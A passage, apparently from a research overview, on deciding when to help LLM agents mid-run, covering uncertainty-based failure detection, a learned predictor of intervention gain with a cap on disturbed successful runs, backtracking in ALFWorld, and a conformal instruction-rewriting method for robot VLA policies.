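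On the main tasks, which involved using simulated apps, the agents' uncertainty identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But when the agents received help at a random step of a run that had succeeded, some of the successes became failures whichever kind of help they received, up to 14% for one agent and 32% for the other. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because repeating a run without help can also change the result.

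The second agent succeeded in 65.5% of its original runs. Giving it the most harmful kind of help at a random step of every run would lower its success rate by 21 percentage points through runs that had originally succeeded. To offset that loss, the help would have to turn 61% of the runs that had failed into successes.

Knowing that a run will fail is also not enough to know when to help. Of the uncertainty measures, the probability that the model gave to its own step being correct was the most consistent guide to the steps where help worked, but it was among the weakest at detecting failing runs. Finding the agent's first mistake wasn't enough either, because in runs that help could rescue, that mistake was usually in the last third, while the most useful steps for helping were in the middle.

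Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict, at each step, how much the score would change if the agent received help. Their system intervenes only if the predicted gain is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system would disturb no more than a chosen share, between 5% and 30%, of successful training runs. The system improved the results in all 12 combinations of tasks, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. Removing the limit on disturbed runs reduced the gain in nine of the 12.

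Some of these gains depended on returning to an earlier step after the run had finished. A robot can't do this after an irreversible action, such as breaking a cup. In ALFWorld, the second agent's success rate rose from 52.5% to 78.4% when the system could go back, but only to 71.1% when it had to decide during the run.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies a similar limit to robots. Its system can replace a person's instruction with wording that may work better for the robot's policy. A conformal threshold limits how often the system replaces an instruction that would have worked better. As with the other conformal methods, engineers would have to recalibrate this threshold if the robot's tasks or surroundings changed.
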